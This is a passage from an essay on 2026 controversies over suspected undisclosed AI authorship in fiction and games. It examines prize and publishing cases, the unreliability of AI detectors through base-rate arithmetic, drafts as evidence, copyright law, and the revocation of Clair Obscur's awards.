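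Dutton would accept half of this. He expected recording engineers to get credit one day for altering a pianist's tempo, and he didn't object, as long as listeners knew they were hearing a collaboration. Airbrushes and synthesizers had already changed what counts as an achievement. But he would say it matters how someone made the music, because listeners who don't know can't tell whose skill they are enjoying. In Ghostwriter's case, some of the pleasure came from two singers who had not taken part.

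The drum machine is also a limited precedent. It replaced one part of a song, and someone still had to write the rest, whereas a model can generate the whole song. Alice Helliwell, a philosopher in the same round table, stresses how much the human contribution varies. One person types a single prompt into DALL-E, while another selects or makes the pictures used to train their own system, and people call both results "AI art". A viewer who wants to give the second artist credit needs to know more than whether AI was involved.

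## The Commonwealth Short Story Prize: a story praised, then suspected

Van Meegeren confessed to forging the Vermeers that experts had admired, but this case has no confession. In May 2026, the judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize picked a winner, people online said that AI had written his story, and he said that he had written it himself.

The London-based Commonwealth Foundation runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for unpublished fiction by writers from Commonwealth countries. According to Scroll, five regional winners receive £2,500 each and the overall winner receives £5,000. Writers submitted 7,806 stories for the 2026 prize, according to the foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*. The judges chose "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian poet Jamir Nazir, as the Caribbean winner. In the story, a poor farmer becomes obsessed with a woman who works in the village rum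 shack and plans to kill his wife by tricking her into falling into a well. Sharma Taylor, the judge for the Caribbean, called Nazir's language "sublime—precise yet richly evocative".

### From praise to accusation

The literary magazine Granta published the five winning stories online in mid-May. On 18 May the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted that a ChatGPT story had won the prize, and pointed to its "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences. Pangram's *AI is writing prize-winning fiction* (2026) reports that another user then ran the story through Pangram, which rated it 100% AI-generated. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor widely followed for his writing on AI, shared the result and called the affair a Turing test "of sorts", a test of whether a machine can pass for a person.

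James O'Sullivan, who writes about computational methods for studying literature, gave the most detailed account of the signs of AI writing that readers thought they had seen. The story opens with a grove humming at noon. The narrator says that the hum comes neither from bees nor from a cutlass on vine before describing it as a "belly sound" under the earth. In *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, O'Sullivan (2026) calls saying what something is not before saying what it is one of the most reliable habits of language models when asked to sound literary. He also lists odd pairings of noun and verb, mirrored symbols, and aphorisms such as "A story is a well. It eats sound until somebody throws a rope."

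Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* recounts that some people investigated Nazir and found LinkedIn posts enthusiastic about AI and a portrait that looked AI-generated. The Trinidadian novelist Kevin Jared Hosein, a former winner of the prize, said that Nazir had admitted altering the portrait with AI, and asked why Nazir would have stopped there. But many people who would never let a model write for them use software to improve a photograph. The portrait shows that Nazir was willing to use AI for something, as many writers are.

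### Granta asks a chatbot

Granta's editors had no part in choosing the winners. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said in a statement that the magazine had shown the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It added that a few passages, including a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, didn't fit the pattern and probably contained any human core the story had.

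Rausing was more cautious than many of the people who repeated her statement. She wrote that the judges might have rewarded "AI plagiarism", but also that "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know", and that Claude's criticism might reflect a bias. O'Sullivan's essay presented this as an internal review by Granta that had reached a conclusion, whereas Granta had described asking a chatbot a question.

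Claude's answer is weaker evidence than a detector's result, which is itself uncertain. A general chatbot can produce a fluent critique of almost any text, and Rausing cited no record of how often Claude gets this question right. Haverals and Martin found that language models often reversed their reasons for preferring a passage when the researchers swapped the authors' names. Asking whether a story is AI-generated also introduces the suspicion before the model begins its assessment.

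### The Foundation's review and Nazir's account

The Foundation first said that the prize had to operate "on the principle of trust" because there was no reliable way to detect AI. *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago who won prize* (Gibbs and Coto, 2026) reports that the Foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook, promised a full review three days later.

The review took about a month. The Foundation interviewed all five regional winners about how they had worked, and examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On 22 June, the Foundation said it was satisfied that no winner had used AI to write their story (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). At the end of June, it named Nazir the overall winner.

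It had not used detectors because, Farook said, they cannot provide conclusive evidence on their own, and running writers' unpublished work through them raises questions of ownership and consent. The second reason makes sense for 7,800 unpublished entries but is much weaker for five stories that anyone could already read on Granta's website and copy into a detector.

By then Granta had ended the partnership. Its board said it would no longer publish work chosen by outside organisations, "for the sake of our own editorial integrity". It noted that the authors had strongly rejected the accusations, and it did not say that any of them had used AI. The Foundation replied that it respected the decision and still had confidence in its judges.

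Nazir says the story grew out of his childhood in rural Trinidad, where he walked to school past rum shops full of cane workers and saw what alcohol did to their families. He told the Observer that chronic health conditions stop him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and makes few changes by keyboard. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) adds that he wrote six or seven drafts. He often worked on his phone, which showed him only a few lines at a time, and he refined each line before starting the next.

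If he wrote the story by polishing one line at a time on a small screen, that could help explain why so many of its sentences sound like aphorisms, one of the features that made readers suspicious. It could equally be a coincidence, and the Foundation has not published the drafts that would let others judge.

### Sublime, or like sunrise over a sink

After the accusation became public, readers dissected the story's descriptions online, including "the roof talks back in a dry moan" and "air clung thick as porridge skin," according to Gibbs and Coto. Marlon James, the Jamaican novelist who won the Booker Prize, asked people to forget AI for a second and consider that a story had won an international competition with the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink." Hosein thought that the metaphors did nothing for the characters and that the story never stayed with one moment long enough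 to build tension.

Taylor had praised the same prose for its "vivid, lush imagery" and "remarkable economy". Compact's *The AI Serpent in the Literary Grove* (2026) points out that readers then held this language against the story. But she was describing the writing as a whole and did not single out the girl's smile or the porridge skin, so she may have loved those phrases or forgiven them for the sake of the rest.

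The praise and the mockery came from different people, so the case is not clear evidence of the disclosure penalty. Taylor and her colleagues did not change their minds, and after the review Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called the story "original, poetic and deeply moving". The critics gave their opinions after the accusation had spread, so nobody knows what they would have thought of the story before then, and James might have laughed at the sink anyway.

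Even so, the suspicion that a model wrote the story probably influenced how some critics read it. Hosein said he always finds AI stories "floaty", so his complaint about this one was partly about AI stories in general. On Dutton's view, anyone who came to believe that a model wrote the story could reasonably stop crediting it with the "restraint" and "quiet authority" that Taylor praised, and perhaps the "economy" too, but the imagery would be just as lush.

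The critics who thought the story was both AI-generated and bad had two reasons to object, so their anger doesn't show whether bad taste or hidden authorship drove the backlash. The scale of the reaction is better evidence. Juries give prizes to overwritten stories fairly often, and O'Sullivan says he had seen terrible writing celebrated long before generative AI. Usually some other writers grumble, but this story became international news because people thought a machine had written it.

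Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), written from the Caribbean, takes up the question without assuming that Nazir did anything wrong. A friend asked the writer whether a good story becomes less good if someone proves that AI wrote it. The writer thought it does, for much the same reason as Flight: an AI-written story lacks the human experience that gives stories their power.

### Caribbean English and literary fashion

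Global Voices also suggests that readers may have mistaken a Caribbean way of talking for a machine's. The article describes Caribbean speakers as taking a long, winding route to the point, which can lead to a lot of dashes in writing. Nazir used about 28 in 3,385 words, or roughly one every 120 words. The "not this, but that" construction is also much older than ChatGPT. Because Nazir dictates his fiction, he might be especially likely to carry habits of speech into it.

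This is a good reply to anyone who treats the dashes as evidence of AI, but a weaker one to O'Sullivan, who relied mainly on the aphorisms and the symmetry. Long-winded speech doesn't explain those. Two of the story's harshest critics, James and Hosein, are also Caribbean novelists and are unlikely to have been confused by the local English.

The critic Lina Abushouk, whom Global Voices quotes at length, makes a stronger argument, about literary fashion. She says prize culture has come to expect a certain kind of postcolonial story, full of atmosphere, landscape, labour, poverty and endurance. A language model asked for literary fiction set in the Caribbean will produce the most probable version of that story, because it learned from stories that editors and juries have already rewarded. In her view, the scandal is that the formula was so well established that a machine could copy it.

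Human writers can learn the formula as well, by reading the winners of earlier prizes. If so, the supposed signs of AI are poor evidence in exactly this kind of fiction. What matters is how much more often a mannerism turns up in AI stories than in human stories *of the same type*. Suppose mirrored symbols appear in 60% of AI-written literary stories. If they appear in only 5% of ordinary human prose, they look damning, but if half of all human prize entries have them too, they tell a reader almost nothing. (These percentages are invented.)

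Several of the judges came from the regions whose stories they were judging. Abushouk thinks this makes matters worse, since it would mean that the expectations have spread to the people they were once imposed on. She compares the case to that of the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola, whose London publisher in the 1950s, she says, valued his irregular English as a mark of authenticity. She is criticizing the jury's taste, so her argument doesn't depend on whether Nazir used ChatGPT.

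### How far to trust a detector

Developers usually train a detector on many texts they know to be human-written or AI-generated, until it finds patterns that separate the two. The detector then looks for those patterns in new texts. Pangram's 100% meant that it had classed the whole story as AI-generated, not that the classification was certain to be correct.

AI detectors can miss AI-written text or flag human writing. One detector, Pangram, missed nearly all the passages from Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned model, so passing a detector doesn't prove that a person wrote a text.

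False positives are the greater danger to writers. Nazir argued on LinkedIn that detectors are "completely unreliable" and misjudge highly polished human prose. O'Sullivan, writing in May, before the review, also suspected the story but condemned the way people had accused its author. He calls detectors useless and says they disproportionately flag non-native English speakers. Global Voices relays the story of a Trinidadian schoolgirl who adds errors to her coursework because her school's checker treats a perfect paper as AI, then loses marks for the errors.

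How often an accusation is wrong depends on both the detector and how many people are cheating. In a hypothetical case, the Foundation might have run all 7,806 entries through a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated stories and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. These rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of Pangram or any other product.

If AI wrote 1% of the entries, or 78 stories, the detector catches 74 of them. It also flags 1% of the 7,728 human stories, which is 77. Slightly more than half of the 151 writers it flags are innocent, even though it classifies 99% of the entries correctly.

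| Share of entries written by AI | AI stories the detector flags | Human stories it flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 742 | 70 | 9% |
| 1% | 74 | 77 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 78 | 91% |

The number of wrongly flagged writers hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all entrants are honest in all three. But as cheating gets rarer, fewer of the flagged writers are guilty, so a flag is weaker evidence of cheating. A better detector helps a lot. If it wrongly flagged only one human story in a thousand, the number of innocent writers flagged in the middle row would fall from 77 to about 8.

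The actual accusations began when a reader found one story suspicious and a detector seemed to confirm the suspicion. A detector's flag is stronger evidence when there was already an independent reason for doubt, but it adds less if the reader's suspicion and the detector's result were based on the same mannerisms, as they may have been here.

A research scientist at Pangram also tested other winners of the prize. According to Scroll, she found no sign of AI in any story from before 2025, but the software classed three of the five 2026 winners as partly or wholly AI-generated. If she checked all five regional winners for each year from 2012 to 2024, she tested 65 stories without a false flag. A detector that wrongly flagged more than about 4.5% of such stories would have less than a 5% chance of clearing all 65. However, Pangram sells the detector, and its training data may have included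 stories that had been online for years.

Three flags out of five are hard to explain by chance. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human stories, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag three or more in a group of five human stories about once in 100,000 groups. But the mistakes may not be independent. If the judges liked a style of prose that the detector tends to misclassify, it could wrongly flag several winners at once. With an error rate of 30% for that style, it would flag three or more out of five about one time in six.

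Either Pangram does far worse on this sort of fiction than it did on the earlier winners, or the Foundation's review missed something, perhaps more than once. The Foundation's access to the drafts gives some reason to accept its finding. The arithmetic isn't enough to establish what any one of the three writers did. All three denied the accusation, and the Foundation, the only body that has examined their drafts, cleared them.

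### "Wild Horse Country"

In November 2026, first-time novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent because of a flag from the same company's software. The agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, was selling Mertens's *Wild Horse Country*, a love story set at a mustang sanctuary in Nevada, to publishers in several countries. O'Keefe explained what happened in a letter to colleagues. Schmidt reproduced the letter on Substack from Jeff Sneider's entertainment newsletter.

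O'Keefe had asked O'Connor Mertens at the start whether she had used AI, and O'Connor Mertens categorically said no. The agency's contract also forbids clients to use AI in creating their work, except for background research. O'Keefe had run parts of the novel through two detectors, from Grammarly and Winston, and both had classed them as human-written. Then a British publisher told her that Pangram Pro indicated that the text contained AI-generated writing. O'Connor Mertens showed O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of plans for the plot and characters. She said she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but had not used a language model to write her prose.

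O'Keefe dropped her anyway, "out of an abundance of caution", and said she would suspend or unwind every deal. According to her letter, the publisher's warning came at nine o'clock that morning. *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools, reports that the deals included a two-book agreement with Ullstein in Germany and offers from the Netherlands and Italy, and that the author is taking legal advice. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026), O'Connor Mertens says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the novel herself.

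A two-to-one split among detectors doesn't settle whether the text was AI-generated. A detector that misses a lot of AI text will classify almost anything as human, so the first two results are reassuring only if those detectors usually catch AI prose. O'Keefe tested portions of the book, and the publisher may have tested different ones. She gave no reason for believing Pangram except that it was "more sophisticated", and she treated its result as contradicting her client's account, although the software could have been wrong.

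The letter doesn't criticize the writing. Publishers had been competing for the book, and its quality presumably hadn't changed when the deals collapsed. Suspicion of hidden AI use and the agency's flat refusal to handle any work that is "AI generated or enhanced" can explain the collapse, but taste can't. Publishers have also cancelled novels after such allegations, so an agent has commercial reasons to be nervous whatever she privately believes.

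### What drafts can prove

O'Connor Mertens offered much the same sort of evidence as the Commonwealth winners. It enabled them to keep their prizes, but she still lost her deals. The Foundation spent a month considering the evidence, while O'Keefe seems to have taken less than a day.

Unlike a detector's result, drafts are direct evidence of how someone wrote a text. Many word processors keep a version history, a record of changes that may show a writer spending three evenings on a paragraph, moving a scene, and cutting a character after months. A writer who had pasted in a finished chapter would leave a very different record. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, the literary agent Kate McKean (2026) tells anxious authors that if they use a computer, they already have this proof in their time stamps and version history.

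She is a little too reassuring. A model can produce eleven successive drafts of a chapter and a page of character notes in a few minutes, and a determined cheat could copy them out by hand. The timing of the drafts and the small changes between them therefore matter more than the number, because they are much harder to fake. Missing drafts are weak evidence of guilt, since an honest writer may use a program that saves over the old version or may throw her notebooks away.

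Talking with the writer can fill some of the gaps. Jarrel de Matas, who teaches health humanities at the University of Texas Medical Branch, told Global Voices that when he judged case reports by trainee doctors, some presented their work in person much less well than they had written it. Someone who wrote a story can usually explain why the well is there and what the earlier ending was. Such conversations favour confident talkers, so they work best alongside drafts, and the Foundation used both.

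O'Sullivan doubted that prizes could realistically demand drafts when they receive thousands of entries. The Foundation avoided the problem by asking only the five winners for theirs. A prize could do that every year before announcing the results, so that nobody had to defend themselves in public before showing their drafts.

Most writers will never get the chance to defend themselves by showing their drafts. McKean says that 99.9% of the time agents won't run a submission through Pangram, because they have better things to do. If a manuscript feels like AI, she has probably found it boring and can reject it for that reason. If she thought a stranger's novel was great but suspected AI, she would probably still turn it down, trusting that another agent would take it if it was human. She may be right about the other agent, but even a writer with eleven drafts to show would get an ordinary rejection,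 with no accusation to answer.

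## Shy Girl and two other novels: publishers and undisclosed AI use

Three other novels lost publishers in 2026 because people suspected undisclosed AI use, all before Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent that November. Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl* had a mixed reception, but publishers had competed for Jerry Falade's first novel, and Thélyson Orélien's had won a prize. All three authors deny using AI to write their books. If publishers object mainly to bad writing, the two admired books should have fared better.

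### Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl*

In February 2025, Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a lonely woman in debt who agrees to live as a rich man's pet and gradually becomes more like an animal. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, bought the book, released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for April 2026 under its Orbit imprint. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly called the novel a "lackluster sophomore outing" and found little new in it. The British edition sold 1,800 print copies, according to The Washington Times (2026).

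Suspicion had started on Reddit in mid-2025, before the British edition came out. A user who claimed to be a book editor complained that almost every noun had an adjective, actions kept coming with similes, descriptions arrived in lists of three and certain words recurred too often. Wall's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* traces how the discussion spread to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. One video, titled "I'm pretty sure this book is AI slop", reached 1.2 million views, and a detection company scored the book as 78% machine-generated, according to Writeo's *Hachette Pulled a Novel Over AI Accusations. Here Is What Actually Happened* (2026), a post on a software company's blog. Most of these stylistic complaints would count against the novel even if Ballard had written every word, so readers were using the same evidence to judge it both AI-generated and bad.

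In March 2026 the New York Times took its own evidence to Hachette, which soon withdrew the book in both countries. *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026) reports Hachette's claim that Orbit had decided to cancel before the newspaper's article appeared. That may be true, but the reporter's questions could still have prompted the decision. Despite the headline, Hachette did not say definitively how Ballard had written the novel. It said only that it had reviewed the text at length and was committed to "protecting original creative expression and storytelling".

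Ballard says she did not use AI herself, and that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version used it without her knowledge. She told the Times that she could not explain in detail how the acquaintance had edited the book because she was planning legal action. If her account is true, the novel contained AI-generated wording, but she did not set out to deceive anyone. Comparing her unedited manuscript with the published text would be one way to check.

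### Jerry Falade's *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*

Falade is a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. His crime novel follows a man who disposes of corpses for a living, moves from Lagos to Houston and gets involved with a drug cartel. Fourteen publishers bid for it, and Minotaur, part of Macmillan, won with a two-book offer. Reports of the sum range from $2 million to $4 million, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026).

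Lewis (2026) reports in *IP Picks*, a newsletter about books with film potential, that perhaps only one of the fourteen bidders raised doubts about AI. After an editor asked questions, Falade's agents at Europa Content spoke to him again, and on 29 July they withdrew the book. In their email to publishers, quoted in People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026), they still called it an "incredible manuscript". The agents said they could no longer authenticate how it had developed, but they did not say that AI had written it.

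The agents say they asked Falade about AI before the auction and trusted his assurance that he had written the novel "without utilizing AI as a resource in the writing or editorial process". They say parts of his account later changed. Falade says nobody asked him and that he used AI only for research, according to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026).

 

SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) adds that he ran an open-source model on his own computer and asked it about, among other things, the chemistry of disposing of a body. Some of the disagreement may be over what counts as "writing". A novelist who looks up chemistry with a model can honestly say that he didn't use AI to write, but an agent who later learns that he used the model may think he has changed his account.

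The public evidence against Falade is thin. Lewis relays a report that Pangram had found a 97% probability of AI use, but the agents ran no detector. Falade says a journalist put the manuscript through detection software without his consent, and the resulting report listed 18 "not X, but Y" constructions and 46 em dashes. If the journalist submitted a whole novel of about 80,000 words, that is about one dash every 1,700 words, compared with one every 120 in Jamir Nazir's story. In his defence, Falade cites time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages, similar to the evidence that satisfied the Commonwealth Foundation.

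He also told the Guardian it was hard to believe that so many experienced agents and editors would have failed to notice AI writing. This is a weaker defence, because trained writers preferred a fine-tuned model's passages in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. SmarterArticles describes another experiment, in which 119 people saw pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by Agatha Christie or Dorothy L. Sayers and the other a model's rewrite of it. People identified the model's version 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. An editor who reads a whole novel has far more text to judge, but may have no reason to check for AI writing.

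Plagiarism Today considers it significant that the agents, not the publisher, pulled the book, because they gave up a commission of at least $300,000. The agents probably did have serious doubts. But an agency has to keep selling books to the same fourteen publishers, so dropping a questionable book could be in its interest even if it thought the author was probably honest.

### Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir*

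Orélien, a 38-year-old Haitian-Canadian writer, won the Prix du Roman Fnac, a major French literary prize, for his first novel, whose title means "It was either that or die". The novel was also one of sixteen on the first list for the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize. Nwafor (2026) reports in *I didn't use AI to write my novel* that the accusations soon overshadowed the Fnac award.

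The accusations began with an anonymous account on X called "Balance ton Claude", roughly "Expose your Claude". Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that the essayist and Le Figaro columnist Samuel Fitoussi first appeared as an outsider but later admitted belonging to the group behind the account. Pangram's co-founder Max Spero said there was no doubt that the novel contained AI writing, though he acknowledged that his software's analysis was statistical and left some uncertainty. Léa Bory, a specialist in text analysis, said that repeated phrasing, a rhythm of threes and a very uniform style had made her suspicious before she used any detector.

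The Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its prize selection on 25 September, calling it "in all likelihood very largely the product of an artificial intelligence", according to Boursorama's *Thélyson Orélien sorti de la sélection du Goncourt* (2026). The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, later said in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) that all the detectors had agreed, and he also cited revelations of plagiarism.

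The plagiarism claims concern other texts, which Orélien had published in Canada more than ten years earlier. Radio-Canada reported that one of them, an award winner, repeated sentences from a 1960 book almost word for word. Yaktu says Orélien disputes the accusations. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, treats the old plagiarism as documented but objects that people have confused it with the AI claim. The claims may affect how much people trust Orélien's word, but copying from a printed book long before ChatGPT existed is no evidence that a model wrote this novel.

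His Montreal publisher, Boréal, moved more slowly than the Académie. It first suspended promotion of the book, saying this was for Orélien's well-being and that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegations. Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026) reports that Orélien began compiling evidence of his authorship but had stopped by mid-October, as Boréal confirmed to the press. A writer might give up for many reasons, including exhaustion, so his stopping is weak evidence about how he wrote the book.

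On 21 October Boréal ended its relationship with Thélyson Orélien. An outside analysis had found AI-related markers in the metadata (information stored alongside a document's visible text) of some of his novel's files. Fabris (2026), *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*, presents this in its headline as proof that he used AI to write the novel. But Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that the publisher could not establish exactly how AI had been used and thought there might never be a definitive answer.

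Metadata, like drafts, comes from the writer's working files, but a marker in it may show only that some text passed through a program, not whether a model wrote a chapter or corrected its spelling. In RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026), Orélien still denied using AI and insisted that he had written the book himself. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027, because of undisclosed AI use.

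### Did the admired books fare better?

| | *Shy Girl* | *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* | *C'était ça ou mourir* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reception | Mixed | Fourteen bidders | Fnac prize, Goncourt list |
| What the author had said about AI beforehand | Unclear | Agents say he assured them he had used none; he says nobody asked | Unclear |
| Public evidence | Style, detector score | Detector score, and a changed account according to his agents | Style, detectors, file metadata |
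| Author's account | An editor used AI without her knowledge | He used AI only for research | He did not use AI |
| Time from first accusation to losing the publisher | About nine months | Hours, by his account | About a month |
| Reason given | Protecting original expression | Agents could not authenticate the manuscript | AI markers in the files |

The admired books fared no better than *Shy Girl*, which had the worst review but lasted longest. Hachette released it in Britain months after the first accusations, while Falade says his agency dropped him within six hours of the rumours starting. The difference in speed may have causes other than the reviews. By July, publishers had seen what happened to Hachette, and Falade's novel was not due out until 2028, so nobody had to recall any copies.

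Falade's case is the hardest for the taste explanation to account for, because his agents praised the manuscript in the same email that withdrew it. The praise is limited evidence of quality, though, and the fourteen bids are not independent judgments of the writing, because publishers in an auction know that their rivals want the book, and they bid on its likely sales and film prospects as well as its prose. Lewis asks whether AI has become this good or the industry's standards are that low. Both assume that AI wrote the novel, which nobody has established.

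Falade suggests that race played a part. He says that three Black authors won major deals in 2026 that were then cancelled or disrupted over suspected AI use, while popular white writers who talk openly about using AI are "still doing fine", according to Film Stories' *The book deal*. Kalache also sees a history of racial suspicion behind the treatment of Orélien. Falade compares suspected secret use with open use, which people might treat differently whatever the writer's race. Testing his claim would require knowing how many manuscripts by white authors raised similar suspicions and sold anyway, but publishers don't release those figures.

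### A broken promise

Publishers can drop a book because its author broke a promise, regardless of the publisher's view of AI. Hachette requires submissions to be original to the author and asks authors to disclose whether they use AI while writing, according to a statement in Counter Craft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*. Penguin Random House's contracts also require "original" work. The company told Publishers Weekly that because the word is open to interpretation, it has trained its editors to agree with authors and illustrators on limits to AI use.

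The academic publisher Springer Nature has a more exact rule, which requires authors to declare any use of AI beyond copy editing, according to Retraction Watch (2025), whose reporting led the company to retract a book on machine learning. That rule would require Falade to declare the chemistry questions, but O'Connor Mertens's agency allows its clients to use AI for background research, so whether a use of AI breaks an author's promise depends on which rules the author agreed to.

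Rowohlt's decision fits this motive best, because the publisher objected specifically to undisclosed use. Falade's agents also said they could no longer stand behind an assurance. Ballard's case is less clear. If her account is true, she could not have told Hachette about the AI editing until she learned of it, and it isn't known when she did or what Hachette had asked her. The industry consultant Thad McIlroy, quoted by Publishers Weekly, finds it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette knew about the online accusations, because publishers buy self-published books largely for the talk around them. If Hachette did know and released the British edition anyway, a broken promise doesn't explain why it waited until March.

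### Copyright

Another possible motive is financial. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* cites a report in Deadline that Falade's deal failed over fears that nobody could copyright the book or its adaptations. Plagiarism Today warns that a publisher could in theory pay millions for a novel that anyone could freely copy, but this would be true only of a novel with no human authorship.

US copyright protects only what a human has authored. In March 2023, the Copyright Office issued guidance on works that mix human and AI-generated material. Copyright covers the parts a person wrote, their creative changes to generated text, and their creative selection or arrangement of generated passages, but not the generated passages themselves. Anyone registering a work must disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial. In January 2025, the Office added that, with the tools then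 available, prompts alone do not make the user the author of the output.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled that an author must be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. SmarterArticles notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place. Because Thaler claimed no human author, the appeals court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute when working with a model. Jason Allen's lawsuit over his State Fair picture raises that question.

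A novelist who uses AI therefore keeps the copyright in the parts they wrote. If a model generated 30 pages of a 300-page novel and the author wrote the rest, a rival could copy only those 30 pages. Using a model for research doesn't affect the copyright in prose the author then writes. A film of the novel could still be copyrighted, because its makers would own what they added. The studio's risk is that a competitor could also film any part of the story that no human had created.

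A publisher that can't find out which pages of a manuscript the author wrote and which came from AI can't describe the book accurately when registering its copyright, or be sure what it has the exclusive right to sell. The agents' complaint that they could not authenticate Falade's novel therefore matters commercially, whether or not they had copyright in mind.

Wall thinks copyright may also have been a big part of Hachette's decision. But she explains that UK law gave copyright even to computer-generated works, treating the person who made the arrangements for them as the author, though without some of the rights that human authors have. Copyright alone therefore doesn't explain why Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl* in Britain as well, though the publisher may have wanted one policy for both countries. Copyright explains the Goncourt decision even less, because a prize jury doesn't buy publishing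 rights.

### Readers' anger

Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, thinks limits on authors' use of AI usually reflect "a market position rather than purely an ethical principle". She told Publishers Weekly that Hachette became concerned about *Shy Girl* after reviewers and readers began to push back. The timing supports her view, since Hachette acted when a national newspaper was about to bring an argument among online readers to a much larger audience.

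Falade had no public readers yet, so his publisher and agents could only have feared a future reaction, though they had some reason to. In 2026, viewers suspected Hank Green, a video creator with more than three million YouTube subscribers, of using AI after he said "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase that reminded them of a chatbot. According to Axios, he said he had ad-libbed the line, but admitted using AI to find papers for his research and apologised to his audience. If viewers can object to AI that only helped to find sources, Falade's admission about research might have caused trouble even if everyone believed the rest of his account.

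After the accusations had spread, Orélien presented his novel to several hundred people at a festival in Manosque, in the south of France, and they applauded him. But a Quebec book fair, the Salon du livre de l'Estrie, withdrew his invitation as guest of honour. Sales had slowed by mid-October, though the plagiarism claims and the suspended promotion could also have contributed.

Publishers with these different motives would respond differently to an author who discloses AI use before selling a book. A publisher concerned only about broken promises should be willing to buy it. One worried about copyright might ask which passages a model wrote and offer less money. One afraid of how readers will react would need to know whether they object to secrecy or to AI itself. Yaktu reports that the French publisher Éditions de l'Observatoire has announced a "100% human" label for books made without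 AI. It evidently expects some readers to want a human author, not just disclosure of AI use.

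## Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 and the idea of contamination

A "100% human" label raises the question of how much AI a work can contain before it loses the label. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards decided that any amount was disqualifying and took back two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, an acclaimed French role-playing game, because it had been released with AI-generated placeholder art. The studio says it replaced the art within five days of release.

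### Two prizes and a pillar of posters

The art was a texture, a flat picture that a game wraps around a three-dimensional object to make it look like brick, cloth or, in this case, paper. Developers often use a placeholder texture until an artist has finished the real one.

Sandfall Interactive released the game in April 2025. Within days, players shared screenshots of a pillar covered in posters whose words and pictures looked AI-generated. The studio soon replaced the posters, and its patch note referred only to a "placeholder texture", according to PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur over generative AI*. That summer the Spanish newspaper El País quoted François Meurisse, Sandfall's co-founder and producer, as saying that the studio had used some AI, but not much.

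Few people took notice until December, when the head of another studio, Larian, told Bloomberg that his company was using AI tools to develop its next game. Comics Beat reports that the interview drew attention back to Meurisse's remark just before the Indie Game Awards. On 18 December *Expedition 33* won Game of the Year and Debut Game. Two days later the organisers withdrew both prizes and gave them to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*.

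The organisers gave two reasons. Their rules make any game developed using generative AI "strictly ineligible for nomination", and a representative of Sandfall had agreed when submitting the game that the studio had used none. On the day of the show, Sandfall confirmed that it had used generative AI. The organisers acknowledged that the studio had since patched out the art, and they still called *Expedition 33* "a wonderful game".

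In a clarification that El País added to its article, Sandfall says some of the team briefly tried the first AI tools in 2022 to make temporary textures. Its testers missed one of these textures before release. The game's director, Guillaume Broche, gives the same account in Push Square's *Everything will be made by humans* (2025). He says that using AI "felt wrong", that people made the concept art and performed the voices, and that people will make everything in the studio's future games.

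*Expedition 33* kept its other major awards. Video Games Chronicle's *Clair Obscur* (2025) lists nine prizes, including Game of the Year and Best Art Direction, from The Game Awards, a much bigger ceremony held earlier that month.

On the grid of quality and disclosure, *Expedition 33* is good work with hidden AI. Its quality is unusually easy to establish because the organisers praised the game in the statement that disqualified it, so the taste explanation can't explain their decision. The hidden-authorship explanation does better, but players who thought that people had made the game were almost entirely right, and by December the posters they saw were human-made. Contamination, the idea that any contact with AI spoils a whole work, seems to explain the decision better.

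### Pollution and contagion

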